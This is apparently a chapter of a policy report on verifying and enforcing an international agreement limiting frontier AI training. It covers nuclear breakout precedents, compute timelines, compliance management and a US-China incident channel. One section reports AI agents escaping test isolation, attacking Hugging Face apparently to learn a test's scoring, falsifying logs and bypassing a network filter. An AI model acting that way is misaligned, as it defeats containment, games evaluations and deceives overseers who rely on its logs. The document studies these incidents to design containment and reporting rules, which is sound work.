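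These goals cover only detection, and because they roughly match the conversion times, they leave almost no time to decide and act. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, found the one-month goal puzzling because it is longer than the time needed to make weapon parts from metal, yet far too short for diplomacy. IAEA staff would not even have time to report to the agency's board and for the board to report to the UN Security Council. Cochran considered 7–10 days a realistic estimate for making the parts, because Los Alamos seems to have made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

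The goals date from 1977, when an expert group offered its figures as provisional guidelines. According to Cochran, inspections were less frequent than the goals implied because resources were tight and member states resisted. Drafters of an AI agreement should also expect their first estimates to stay in use for a long time, and inspections to be less frequent than those estimates require.

### The one-year target in the Iran deal

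The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed much more time for a response. In debates over the deal, breakout time usually meant the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) puts it at two to three months before an interim deal in 2013, and about twelve months under the 2015 deal. The negotiators gained the extra time by limiting Iran to 5,060 centrifuges for enriching uranium for ten years, and to 300 kg of low-enriched uranium for fifteen years. Iran also had to give up its stock of uranium enriched to 20%, because reaching that level takes about 90% of the effort of reaching weapons grade.

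The time needed for a response depends on what the response is. The American negotiators wanted a year so that they would have time to act. Gary Samore, who had coordinated White House policy on weapons of mass destruction, said that a year's notice would give "more than enough time to destroy the facility", according to the Wisconsin Project's *What Does a One-Year Breakout Really Mean*. The Center on Global Energy Policy describes a year as reasonable but not necessarily the minimum. It adds that before the deal Iran would have needed only a few months to break out, and the United States knew even then that it could stop a breakout by force.

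Critics thought a year was too short. Mosaic's *Iran Negotiations Will Fail Even If They Succeed* (2014) quotes the arms control scholar Emily Landau, who doubted that the "detection-decision-action" process would run as smoothly as the negotiators expected. She predicted disputes over how to interpret the evidence, and political obstacles at every stage. Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb* similarly argues that it might take months before the director of American intelligence was confident enough to put a case for action to the president.

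Events never settled the argument, because Iran did not dash for a bomb while the deal was working. The United States withdrew in 2018, and from May 2019 Iran breached the limits openly and in small steps, apparently to win relief from sanctions. The Arms Control Association (2021) estimated that Iran's breakout time had fallen to three or four months by December 2020. This is a reason not to treat a short breakout time as proof of a violation, since it measures what a state could do and reveals little about what it intends. Breakout time can also fall without a breach. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that it would drop to about ten weeks in the deal's thirteenth year even if Iran complied fully.

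Iran's breakout time also ended well before any harm could occur, at the point when Iran would have enough enriched uranium for a weapon. Former American officials thought Iran would need about another year to turn that uranium into a weapon. Enforcers of an AI agreement may not have this extra time, because a developer can run a model as soon as it has finished training.

### The same calculation for AI

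If a violator has to train a new model, the main part of the breakout time is

training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × useful speed of each chip).

An H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second if it runs at about 40% of its peak speed with 16-bit numbers. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. It would take about four years to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the largest training run in Epoch AI's estimates of September 2025. A cluster of 100,000 would pass the limit in about 7 hours and match the largest run in about 145 days.

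| H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 289 days | 4 years | 40 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 145 days | 4 years |
| 250,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 58 days | 19 months |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 14 days | 145 days |

Suppose that harm becomes irreversible once a cluster has performed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the other parties need 14 days to detect a violation, 35 to decide and 30 to act. The 14 days are a guess, and the other two figures match the Iran deal's timetable for restoring UN sanctions. The response would take 79 days in total. It would finish 66 days before a cluster of 100,000 chips reached the threshold, but three weeks after a cluster of 250,000 chips did. With about 183,000 chips, the cluster would reach the threshold just as the response finished.

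Faster detection alone would not be enough to stop a run on the larger cluster in time. Even if the parties noticed the violation on the first day, deciding and acting would take another 65 days, and the run takes 58. If they could decide within a week, however, the whole response would take 51 days, ending a week before the run does. The 30 days for action would have to include whatever stops the run, because sanctions that take effect on day 51 would not switch off the chips.

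A large state could own a quarter of a million chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data showing 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, with 1.12 million attributed to China. Some of those are probably slower than an H100, and joining so many chips for a single training run is a difficult engineering problem, but the larger cluster in the example would be less than a quarter of the Chinese total.

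The assumed training speed matters as much as the number of chips. In one calculation, Scher and colleagues assume that a violator trains with 8-bit numbers at half the chip's peak speed for that format, an assumption they call realistic but optimistic. That is about two and a half times the speed used here. If 8-bit training worked equally well, 100,000 chips would finish in about 58 days, and the response would again be late.

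Averages can hide failures too. Suppose the parties detect nine out of ten violations after 14 days and the tenth after 90. Their average response takes about 87 days, well below the 145 days that a violator with 100,000 chips needs. But the response to the tenth violation takes 155 days, so that violation succeeds. Designers should therefore test the inequality with a slow response and a fast violator.

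### Catching the cluster before the run

If the threshold is low, the other parties have almost no chance of stopping a run before it passes the legal limit. A response that takes 79 days could stop a run short of 10²⁴ FLOP only if the cluster had fewer than about 370 chips. Clusters that small are also hard to find. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether authorities could find clusters of 1,000 chips, and expect that finding clusters of fewer than 100 would be quite difficult.

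The parties therefore have to detect the illegal cluster. If an agreement forbids unmonitored clusters as well as large training runs, the violation begins when someone starts to gather chips or construct a building. A violator who built a site for 10,000 chips in 120 days, about the record for a frontier data centre, and needed three days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP would give the others 123 days. Since they need 65 days to decide and act, they would have to discover the construction within 58 days. If the violator already had a suitable building, the others would lose most of that time.

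Declared clusters pose a different problem, because the chips are already installed and connected. A state that expels the inspectors reveals at once that something is wrong, but it can start a forbidden run the same day. The MIRI team's draft calls for challenge inspections on a 24-hour timeline. 10,000 chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, and 100,000 chips do so in less than eight hours. An inspector who has to travel will usually be too late to prevent a breach of the limit. The draft also calls for continuous monitoring inside declared sites, so someone will probably at least notice the run quickly.

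A low threshold is still useful because it leaves a safety margin. In the example with 100,000 chips, the run becomes illegal after seven hours and dangerous after 145 days, so the parties have nearly 145 days to respond. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the first 29 days of the same run would be legal, leaving 116 days to respond.

### What the calculation leaves out

The biggest unknown is how much compute is dangerous. In the table, a 79-day response against 250,000 chips finishes with more than a year to spare if the danger begins at 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but more than two months too late if it begins at 10²⁶. Nuclear inspectors can base their figures on physics, although experts dispute those too. Cochran and colleagues proposed cutting the IAEA's significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. An AI agreement will have to set its figure with far less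 evidence. It is safer to choose a low one and recalculate it as compute requirements fall.

Fine-tuning and inference can add capability without a new large training run. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and inference is running it. A cluster of 10,000 chips would exceed the MIRI draft's cap on post-training, 10²³ FLOP, in about seven hours. A state that already holds a frontier model may have done most of the work, much like Iran with its uranium enriched to 20%. It could also give the model more computing time per task, which the formula for training time does not count. Scher and colleagues worry that somebody will find a much better way to use fine-tuning or inference, perhaps with little warning.

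A violator who steals a model's weights doesn't need time to train it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection could copy in a little over two hours. The thief would still need chips to run the model, but many fewer than the developer needed to train it. If running the model is enough to make it dangerous, the breakout time could be less than a day, too short for any plausible council to reach a decision. The parties would have to rely on preventing the theft, or on not having trained such a model in the first place.

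**AI that speeds up AI research** could reduce the time left to respond after a violation has begun. Suppose that 100,000 chips are halfway through the 145-day run when AI systems find a method that needs only a tenth of the compute. If the developer could use it for the rest of the run, training would end after about 80 days, one day after the response. In practice the developer might have to restart training to use the new method, but the complete new run would take only two weeks. Scher and colleagues think this kind of feedback loop might produce much more capable systems within months or a couple of years. That estimate is speculative, but it is a reason to plan for a margin of more than a few days between the response and the end of training.

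Some of the gaps give the parties that want to stop the violation more time. Large runs sometimes crash, developers do a lot of experiments before they start one, and a new model might need weeks of further work before it could do irreversible harm. Relying on these delays would be unwise, because a violator could do many of the experiments legally, below the threshold, before the violation begins. It would be sensible to copy the IAEA's assumption that a state has prepared everything in advance.

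### Keeping existing chips or decommissioning them

The quickest way to lengthen breakout time is to reduce the number of chips. All the main drafts leave some existing chips in use, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that violated their draft agreement might therefore be able to build ASI quickly, leaving others little time to stop it. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if the parties instead decommissioned existing chips and the factories and suppliers behind them.

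If a violation left ten years for a response, the parties could take a year to detect it, another to argue about it and several more to apply pressure. They could rely on sanctions, which are slow, and would have less reason to consider force. That much time might have satisfied even the critics of the one-year target for Iran.

MIRI's draft agreement keeps the chips because people get a lot of value from running existing models. MIRI is optimistic that strong verification, backed by governments willing to enforce the rules, would still stop a rogue state. This may be right for a small state with a few thousand chips, but it is much less convincing for the United States or China, which could assemble the largest clusters and would also be the hardest to stop. The draft contains several measures that help. It gathers chips into declared sites, which makes them easier to watch and, in a crisis,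 to destroy. The Executive Council may cap annual chip production so that no state builds the capacity for a rapid breakout. Under the draft, a state that withdraws has to help neutralise its clusters over twelve months.

A partial alternative is to switch off surplus chips and store them, but the Iran negotiations showed the weakness of this approach. Because Iran refused to destroy its excess centrifuges, the White House proposed to disconnect them and remove them from use. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) objected that the one-year estimate assumed Iran would bring none of them back into operation for a year after expelling inspectors. Similarly, a state with 100,000 chips running and 150,000 in storage would have a breakout time of 145 days counting only the running chips, but about 67 days if it could reconnect the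 rest in two weeks. The parties should count stored chips as available unless they have confirmed that the chips no longer work.

Stopping chip production and letting existing chips wear out would be easier to negotiate, but it would probably be too slow. Training would take twice as long if half of a state's chips failed within four years, but falling compute requirements would shorten it 81-fold over the same period if they kept dropping threefold a year.

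Decommissioning only slows down states that actually give up their chips. A state that secretly kept 100,000 of them could still reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 145 days, and the others would have no large clusters to catch up with. The parties would want much better evidence that nobody was hiding chips before they agreed to scrap their own.

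## Keeping willing parties in compliance through transparency, dialogue and capacity-building

Most parties to a frontier AI agreement would probably not hide chips or plan secret training runs, but they could still break the rules unintentionally. A government may not know how many chips its companies own, two regulators may count the compute used in the same training run differently, and a developer may lose control of a system it is testing. Threats do little to help a party that wants to comply but doesn't know how. Compliance management tries to keep such parties within the rules through transparency, dialogue, dispute settlement and practical help. Scholars have disagreed since the 1990s about how much it can achieve without penalties.

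### The managerial school and its critics

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes made the case for management in *On Compliance* (1993) and their book *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They presume that states usually intend to keep the treaties they sign, because governments negotiate treaties to suit their own interests and following a settled rule is less work than weighing the pros and cons every time. They blame noncompliance mainly on three things. Treaty language is often ambiguous, so parties can disagree in good faith about what it forbids. Some governments lack the money, expertise or domestic authority to do what they promised. Large economic changes also take time, so a state may be in breach for years while moving toward compliance.

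Chayes and Chayes propose remedies that match these causes of non-compliance. Parties report data, a treaty body asks about the gaps, experts clarify the rules, and richer states pay to help poorer ones comply. Chayes and Chayes accept that some violations are deliberate but think these are rare. They expect little from sanctions, which are expensive to impose and which states seldom authorise. Their scheme still puts some pressure on states, because a state that cannot explain its conduct loses standing in organisations it depends on.

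The United States and the Soviet Union handled some of their nuclear disputes through a joint commission set up for the purpose. In the 1970s, Soviet officials complained there that shelters over American missile silos were blocking the view of Soviet satellites. The Americans answered that the shelters protected construction work from the weather. They later made the shelters much smaller, and the commission never had to decide whether anyone had meant to cheat.

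George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They agree that states comply with most treaties most of the time, but they think the main reason is that most treaties require little. They call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently than they would have without it. Deeper treaties offer larger joint benefits, but they also give each party more to gain from cheating, so they need stronger enforcement. If states mainly sign treaties they would have kept anyway, we can learn little about enforcement from a high compliance rate.

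Suppose states had agreed in September 2025 to ban training runs above 10²⁸ FLOP, about twenty times the largest run at the time. All of them would have complied for a while, but that would not have shown whether they would obey a limit of 10²⁴. The same follows from the inequality in the opening section. In the example there, a state caught cheating lost the equivalent of nine years of cooperation, which is enough to deter cheating that gains two years' worth. If cheating gains twelve years' worth, the parties need a further penalty worth at least three.

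Management can help a little even here, because a state that receives technical aid and other benefits has more to lose by violating the agreement. But this works only if the other parties can still withdraw those benefits after a violation, and they may not be able to if the violation is irreversible.

A weakness of Downs and colleagues' argument is that nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, which makes it easy to call any treaty they kept without sanctions shallow. The argument still looks strong for frontier AI, because a halt well below the present frontier would require companies and governments to give up something they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to get.

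*Paths to Compliance* (Tallberg, 2002) argues, using evidence from the European Union, that management and enforcement work best in combination. The European Commission first helps governments to interpret and apply EU law. If a government still falls short, the Commission sends a formal notice, then a reasoned opinion, and can then take the government to court. Governments settle most cases early, partly because they know what the later steps are.

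The later steps can be slow. The Commission received a complaint about a toxic waste dump in Crete in 1987, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Greece in 1992. In 2000 the court imposed a penalty of €20,000 a day, and Greece closed the dump the following year. EU members have also accepted the court's authority over them, and neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a similar court for AI.

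### How the Montreal Protocol handled violations

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, provides for both help and penalties when a state doesn't comply. A committee of ten parties examines cases brought by another party, the treaty's secretariat, or a state that expects to miss its own target. The committee looks for an amicable solution and makes recommendations to a meeting of all the parties, which can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the state's rights under the treaty, including rights to trade in the chemicals.

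Rich members pay into a Multilateral Fund that covers the extra costs of compliance in developing countries. Developing countries also had about ten more years to meet the original targets. Trade restrictions against non-members gave reluctant states another reason to join.

In 1995 Russia warned the other parties that it would miss the 1 January 1996 deadline for ending production of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals. Its economy had collapsed along with the Soviet Union. The committee treated the warning as a self-report. The parties supported international aid but tied it to detailed data and to restrictions on Russian exports of the chemicals, which Russia resented. Russia did not qualify for the Multilateral Fund, so the Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, and donor governments paid to convert or close factories. Russia stopped producing CFCs in December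 2000, five years late.

Chayes and Chayes could fairly claim this case as a success, since Russia lacked capacity, reported the problem and complied once it had money and time. But it supports Tallberg at least as well, because the aid came with conditions and the export restrictions reduced what Russia could earn by delaying.

A later case fits the managerial school's view less well. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012. Countries had been reporting almost no production since 2006. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced around half of the rise to eastern China, using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile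 found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

In this case, companies deliberately broke the rules and hid their production from the government that was supposed to report it. The treaty's paperwork therefore showed no problem for six years, and scientists found the violation by measuring the air. After they published their findings, dialogue and domestic policing worked quickly. China inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. No public evidence suggests that the Chinese government had ordered the production, and it had little to gain from protecting the offenders.

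Ozone damage depends on the total amount of a chemical released, so six years of extra emissions delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. Taking six years to notice a violation could be fatal to an AI agreement. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the illustrative danger level in the previous section, would take 100,000 H100s 145 days, about one-fifteenth of that time. If compute requirements kept falling threefold a year, the same capability would need only about 7 × 10²³ FLOP after six years. That is below the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so by the time anyone noticed the violation, other developers could match the forbidden model legally.

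Violations of an AI agreement also would not leave traces in the atmosphere that anyone with the right instruments could detect from another country. Inspectors would need other evidence that does not depend on the violator's honesty.

### Clear rules, reports and practical help for AI

Ambiguity is the easiest of the three causes to remove, and drafters can remove much of it before anyone signs. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model, and another 4 × 10²³ running an older model to write the training data. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁴ breaks a limit of 10²⁴ only if the rule counts the compute used to make data, and two honest lawyers could disagree about whether it does. Similar disputes could arise over runs that restart after a crash, or over models made by merging two others.

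An agreement could let developers submit such questions to its technical body before a run begins and rely on the answer. The body should publish its answers, without the commercial details, so that the same rule applies to everyone. However, precise rules make it easier to design a project that stays just inside them. The MIRI draft's broad ban on activities that materially advance toward ASI guards against this, but it brings back some of the ambiguity. A workable compromise might be to set a clear numerical rule for routine cases and let the technical body halt, pending review, any run that seems designed to get around it.

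**Reporting** would begin with each party declaring its chips, data centres and large training runs, followed by regular updates. Even honest declarations will contain errors, and small ones could matter. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million frontier AI chips to China, so a 1% error would be about 11,000 chips. If those were all as fast as H100s, they could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three days. A clerical mistake in a national register could therefore look like a hidden cluster, and the other parties would want to find out quickly whether it was one.

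Parties should expect many corrections in the first year and treat them as a sign that the system is working. If every correction led to an accusation, officials would learn to conceal mistakes. The agreement could promise a milder response to breaches that a party reports promptly and voluntarily, as long as parties cannot use this to finish a forbidden run and then avoid serious consequences by confessing. To qualify for leniency, a party should have to delete the resulting model. Inspectors would still have to check the declarations against the chips themselves.

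**Help with capacity** would matter most outside the United States and China. A small country may have universities, hospitals and start-ups with clusters large enough to fall under the MIRI draft's 120-day deadline, but no office that tracks where those clusters are. A fund could pay for a register, trained inspectors, secure buildings and compensation for owners who have to move their machines. It could also pay for better laboratory security, because a government that leaves model weights poorly protected may cause a violation elsewhere.

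The Montreal Protocol's long grace periods would suit an AI agreement poorly, because the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall about 59,000-fold in ten years at the current rate. A party that cannot set up its own controls within a few months could keep its larger clusters switched off, or let international staff run the monitoring until its own staff are ready.

Technical help can also be misused. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that ran with heavy water from the United States. An AI fund should therefore pay for counting, security and the use of approved models, but not for teaching skills that would help a recipient train new models.

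### When AI agents leave their test environments

A developer can cause serious trouble without intending to. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring program worked. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the agents also tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs.

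Other developers had similar problems. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the breaches dated back to April and happened in tests that people had set up incorrectly. On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause most other work in which its most capable models could use tools.

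| Incident | Began | Notice or public disclosure | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | April | 30 July | 91–120 |
| OpenAI agent enters Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September | 84 |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 5 |
| OpenAI agent queries outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September | 5 or fewer |

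None of these incidents would clearly have broken the main drafts' limits on training compute. An escaped agent could break such a limit by taking control of a large cluster and training a model on it. To cover escapes before that point, drafters would have to add a duty to contain AI systems during training and testing. The duty should apply whether or not the developer was careless, because the other parties need to know about the escape either way, but the response can depend on intent.

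Relying on developers' reports is a problem because a developer cannot report what it has not noticed. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the attack on it four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were responsible. Agents that falsify logs make such incidents harder to notice, so companies would have to keep records on separate systems that the agents under test cannot reach. A technical body could write this standard and help companies adopt it, and few developers would have a reason to resist it.

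### What the Medicare delay would mean

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after the discovery.

The case did not involve a forbidden training run, but its timing is a realistic guide to how long a developer might take to report one. In the previous section's example, the other parties needed 65 days to decide and act, and a cluster of 100,000 chips reached the danger level after 145. If they had learned of that run after 84 days, they would have stopped it on day 149, four days too late. If the developer had reported it on the day of discovery, they would have stopped it between day 109 and day 139, before it reached the danger level. Prompt reporting alone would not have been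 enough against a cluster of 250,000 chips, which reaches the same level in 58 days.

An agreement therefore needs a deadline for reporting and a separate standard for monitoring. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have met a fifteen-day deadline only if it discovered the access on or after 26 August. Even a 24-hour deadline would not have shortened the weeks before discovery. Regular tests, in which an inspector stages a harmless escape and times the developer's reaction, would give developers a reason to shorten that part of the delay.

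States have adopted reporting duties quickly after an accident. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union did not announce it until 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected radiation. Five months later, states adopted a convention that requires its parties to notify other countries of nuclear accidents that could affect them, and the Soviet Union signed it. Reporting an accident did a government little harm compared with the embarrassment of being found out, and governments wanted to hear of the next accident before their own detectors picked up the radiation.

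### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

An AI incident that crosses the Pacific could be more dangerous than the Australian one, because the government affected might mistake it for an attack. China and the United States have begun to work on this. They held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the two teams, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

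At the Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents both official texts, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" does not commit either country to discussing ASI.

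Neither text defines an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end of the line. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert.

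The Shenzhen summit of 18–19 November did not visibly fill these gaps. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump said that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that when reporters asked what those would be, he replied that the two had not discussed definitions.

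The understanding on human involvement in major military operations is even harder to assess. Bessent described it on television, but it appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Suppose an officer spends an hour approving a thousand targets that an AI system has selected. One government could say that a human was involved, and the other could deny it. Chayes and Chayes identify this kind of ambiguity as a source of non-compliance.

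The two sides scheduled another round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, and its possible agenda is more promising than the summit's results. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, says the governments should first agree what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It says they should then settle which incidents to report, how soon and with what information, and what to do about a party that fails to report. The last point would add at least a mild form of enforcement to the dialogue.

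Experts interviewed by VOA differ over which incidents should trigger a notice. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in China or the United States could be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. Triolo's trigger would have covered the Medicare incident if it had happened in either country, while Chan's might not have. Chan's would produce far fewer notices but give less warning, because the harm would already have begun. A sensible design would report minor intrusions to technical staff and involve political leaders only in serious cases.

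Triolo adds that both governments first need domestic rules that require companies to report to them. Otherwise the official on the American end of the line may know less than the company that caused the incident, just as the Australian government knew less than OpenAI from the company's discovery in August until 10 September. He also thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information. A full report could reveal a secret model's abilities or an unrepaired weakness. The first message could cover only when the incident began, which systems are affected, whether it is continuing and how to block it, and technical staff could debate the rest later.

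Under a 1998 agreement, American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. In Shanghai in November, they reviewed how both sides had carried out the agreed rules for encounters between ships and aircraft that year, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A similar annual review would suit AI incidents. Both sides could go through the year's notices, ask why some came late and revise the definitions.

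These military talks have also failed when most needed. China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI dialogue may be just as easy to disrupt, because it is part of the trade talks. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and the United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips days before the Shenzhen summit. The incident channel would be safer with its own staff and a written promise to keep it open during disputes.

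The channel should work better than a limit on training would, because it is shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. Neither government gains much from letting the other mistake an accident for an attack. There is less reason to expect the channel to grow into a limit. VOA cites Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, who thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that the relationship can bear. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI. A working channel could still give officials experience in exchanging technical facts, which they would need before running anything more ambitious.

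### Company pledges and the White House Accord

Company pledges help show how much transparency and goodwill can do alone. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, effective from 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

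Anthropic wrote the policy and could revise it, so removing its most demanding commitment broke no rule and left the company's formal record of compliance intact. Downs and colleagues would predict almost exactly this, because the pledge was deep, keeping it became a greater disadvantage as competitors advanced, and nobody could punish a company for abandoning it. The removal also shows why a limit has to bind competitors together. Anthropic might have kept a promise to pause if it had been confident that its rivals would pause too.

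OpenAI's pauses later in the year are evidence on the other side. The company stopped profitable work after its agents had misbehaved, though no treaty or law required it to. But it had an immediate reason to fix a fault in its own systems, and it chose when to stop and when to resume. A competitor whose agents had caused no trouble would have had much less reason to pause.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September goes a little further, because several rivals accepted the same commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding and said he would appoint someone to oversee it. It sets no limit on training, so it requires much less than the promise Anthropic gave up, and companies will probably find it easier to keep.

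External auditing would mainly help prepare for a future agreement. An auditor could check whether a company can count its training compute correctly, keep reliable logs and detect an escaped agent. To help other states, auditors would have to apply common definitions and report serious failures to a government, which could then pass the reports on through a channel like the one with China. If auditors reported only to the boards that hired them, foreign governments would learn almost nothing. In either case, Chinese developers would need equivalent audits.

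### Where management stops working

Management can prevent many accidents, disputes over unclear rules and failures of domestic control. In these cases the party at fault also wants the problem solved, and clearer definitions, better records or money will often solve it. The CFC-11 case partly fits this description, because the foam manufacturers cheated on purpose but their government was willing to stop them once it knew. A government whose companies are secretly training a forbidden model might react the same way, if someone tells it in time and it does not decide to take over the project.

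Help and dialogue won't stop a government that has decided to break out because it expects a decisive advantage, since it already understands the rule and is able to comply. Dialogue could even help it, because it can keep training while the other parties seek clarification. In the previous section's example, the other parties had 66 days to spare for discussion if the violator used 100,000 chips, and none if it used 250,000. The parties should therefore prepare their response while they ask for an explanation, and set a fixed date after which they will act unless the explanation has satisfied them.

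The EU's practice of escalating enforcement one step at a time needs some changes for frontier AI. The response to a late declaration can start with a letter and an offer of help. But an unexplained cluster of 100,000 chips should trigger an urgent inspection immediately, and its owner should have to stop running it until the questions are resolved.

Even so, an agreement facing deliberate violators needs management, because clearing up innocent anomalies makes the violators easier to find. Suppose monitoring produces 200 anomalies a year and only one is a deliberate violation. An investigator who picks a case at random has a 0.5% chance of finding it. If reports and technical talks explain 190 of the innocent cases, ten cases remain, and the chance rises to 10%. A clever violator will also offer an innocent explanation, so inspectors would have to check some of the explanations that looked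 satisfactory.

Routine contact also builds the trust that keeps willing parties from cheating out of fear. A government that has seen its rival report embarrassing accidents on time has some reason to believe the rival's other declarations. Such reports are only weak evidence that the rival has no secret project, since a state could report every accident at its civilian laboratories and still hide a military laboratory. But without them, each side would have to treat every unexplained event as possible preparation for a breakout.

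North Korea shows how reporting can give early warning even when the reporting party is dishonest. In 1992 it told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but the agency's analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times. Inspectors asked for access to two more sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and announced its withdrawal from the NPT the next month. The false declaration had given inspectors a claim to test thirteen years before the first North Korean nuclear explosion. Other governments used those years badly, and parties to an AI agreement may have only months to act on such a warning.

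## Checking declared chips and data centres

North Korea's 1992 declaration was useful because inspectors could test it against samples. Under a frontier AI agreement, inspectors would have to test claims about calculations, which leave few traces once a chip finishes them. The best evidence is the code, the data and the model's weights, which no owner will want to hand to a rival. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, thinks this rules out a deal with China. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Several research groups think verification is possible, but they admit much of the equipment doesn't exist yet.

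### Declarations and the chip registry

Inspectors would start from each party's declaration of its chips, data centres and training runs. Rules in the European Union, the United States and China already make some developers report on what their systems can do. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that such self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

A chip registry lets inspectors test the declaration. It lists every chip's serial number, owner and location, and the owner has to report when a chip moves, breaks or changes hands. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that inspectors could start at once if governments let them in. Inspectors would count the chips in each building and install cameras to confirm that none leave.

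An owner could hide working chips by reporting them as broken. If 5% of the chips in a cluster of 100,000 failed each year, the owner would write off 5,000 a year. If those were working H100s, they could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. Inspectors would therefore need to see each chip reported as broken and watch somebody destroy it.

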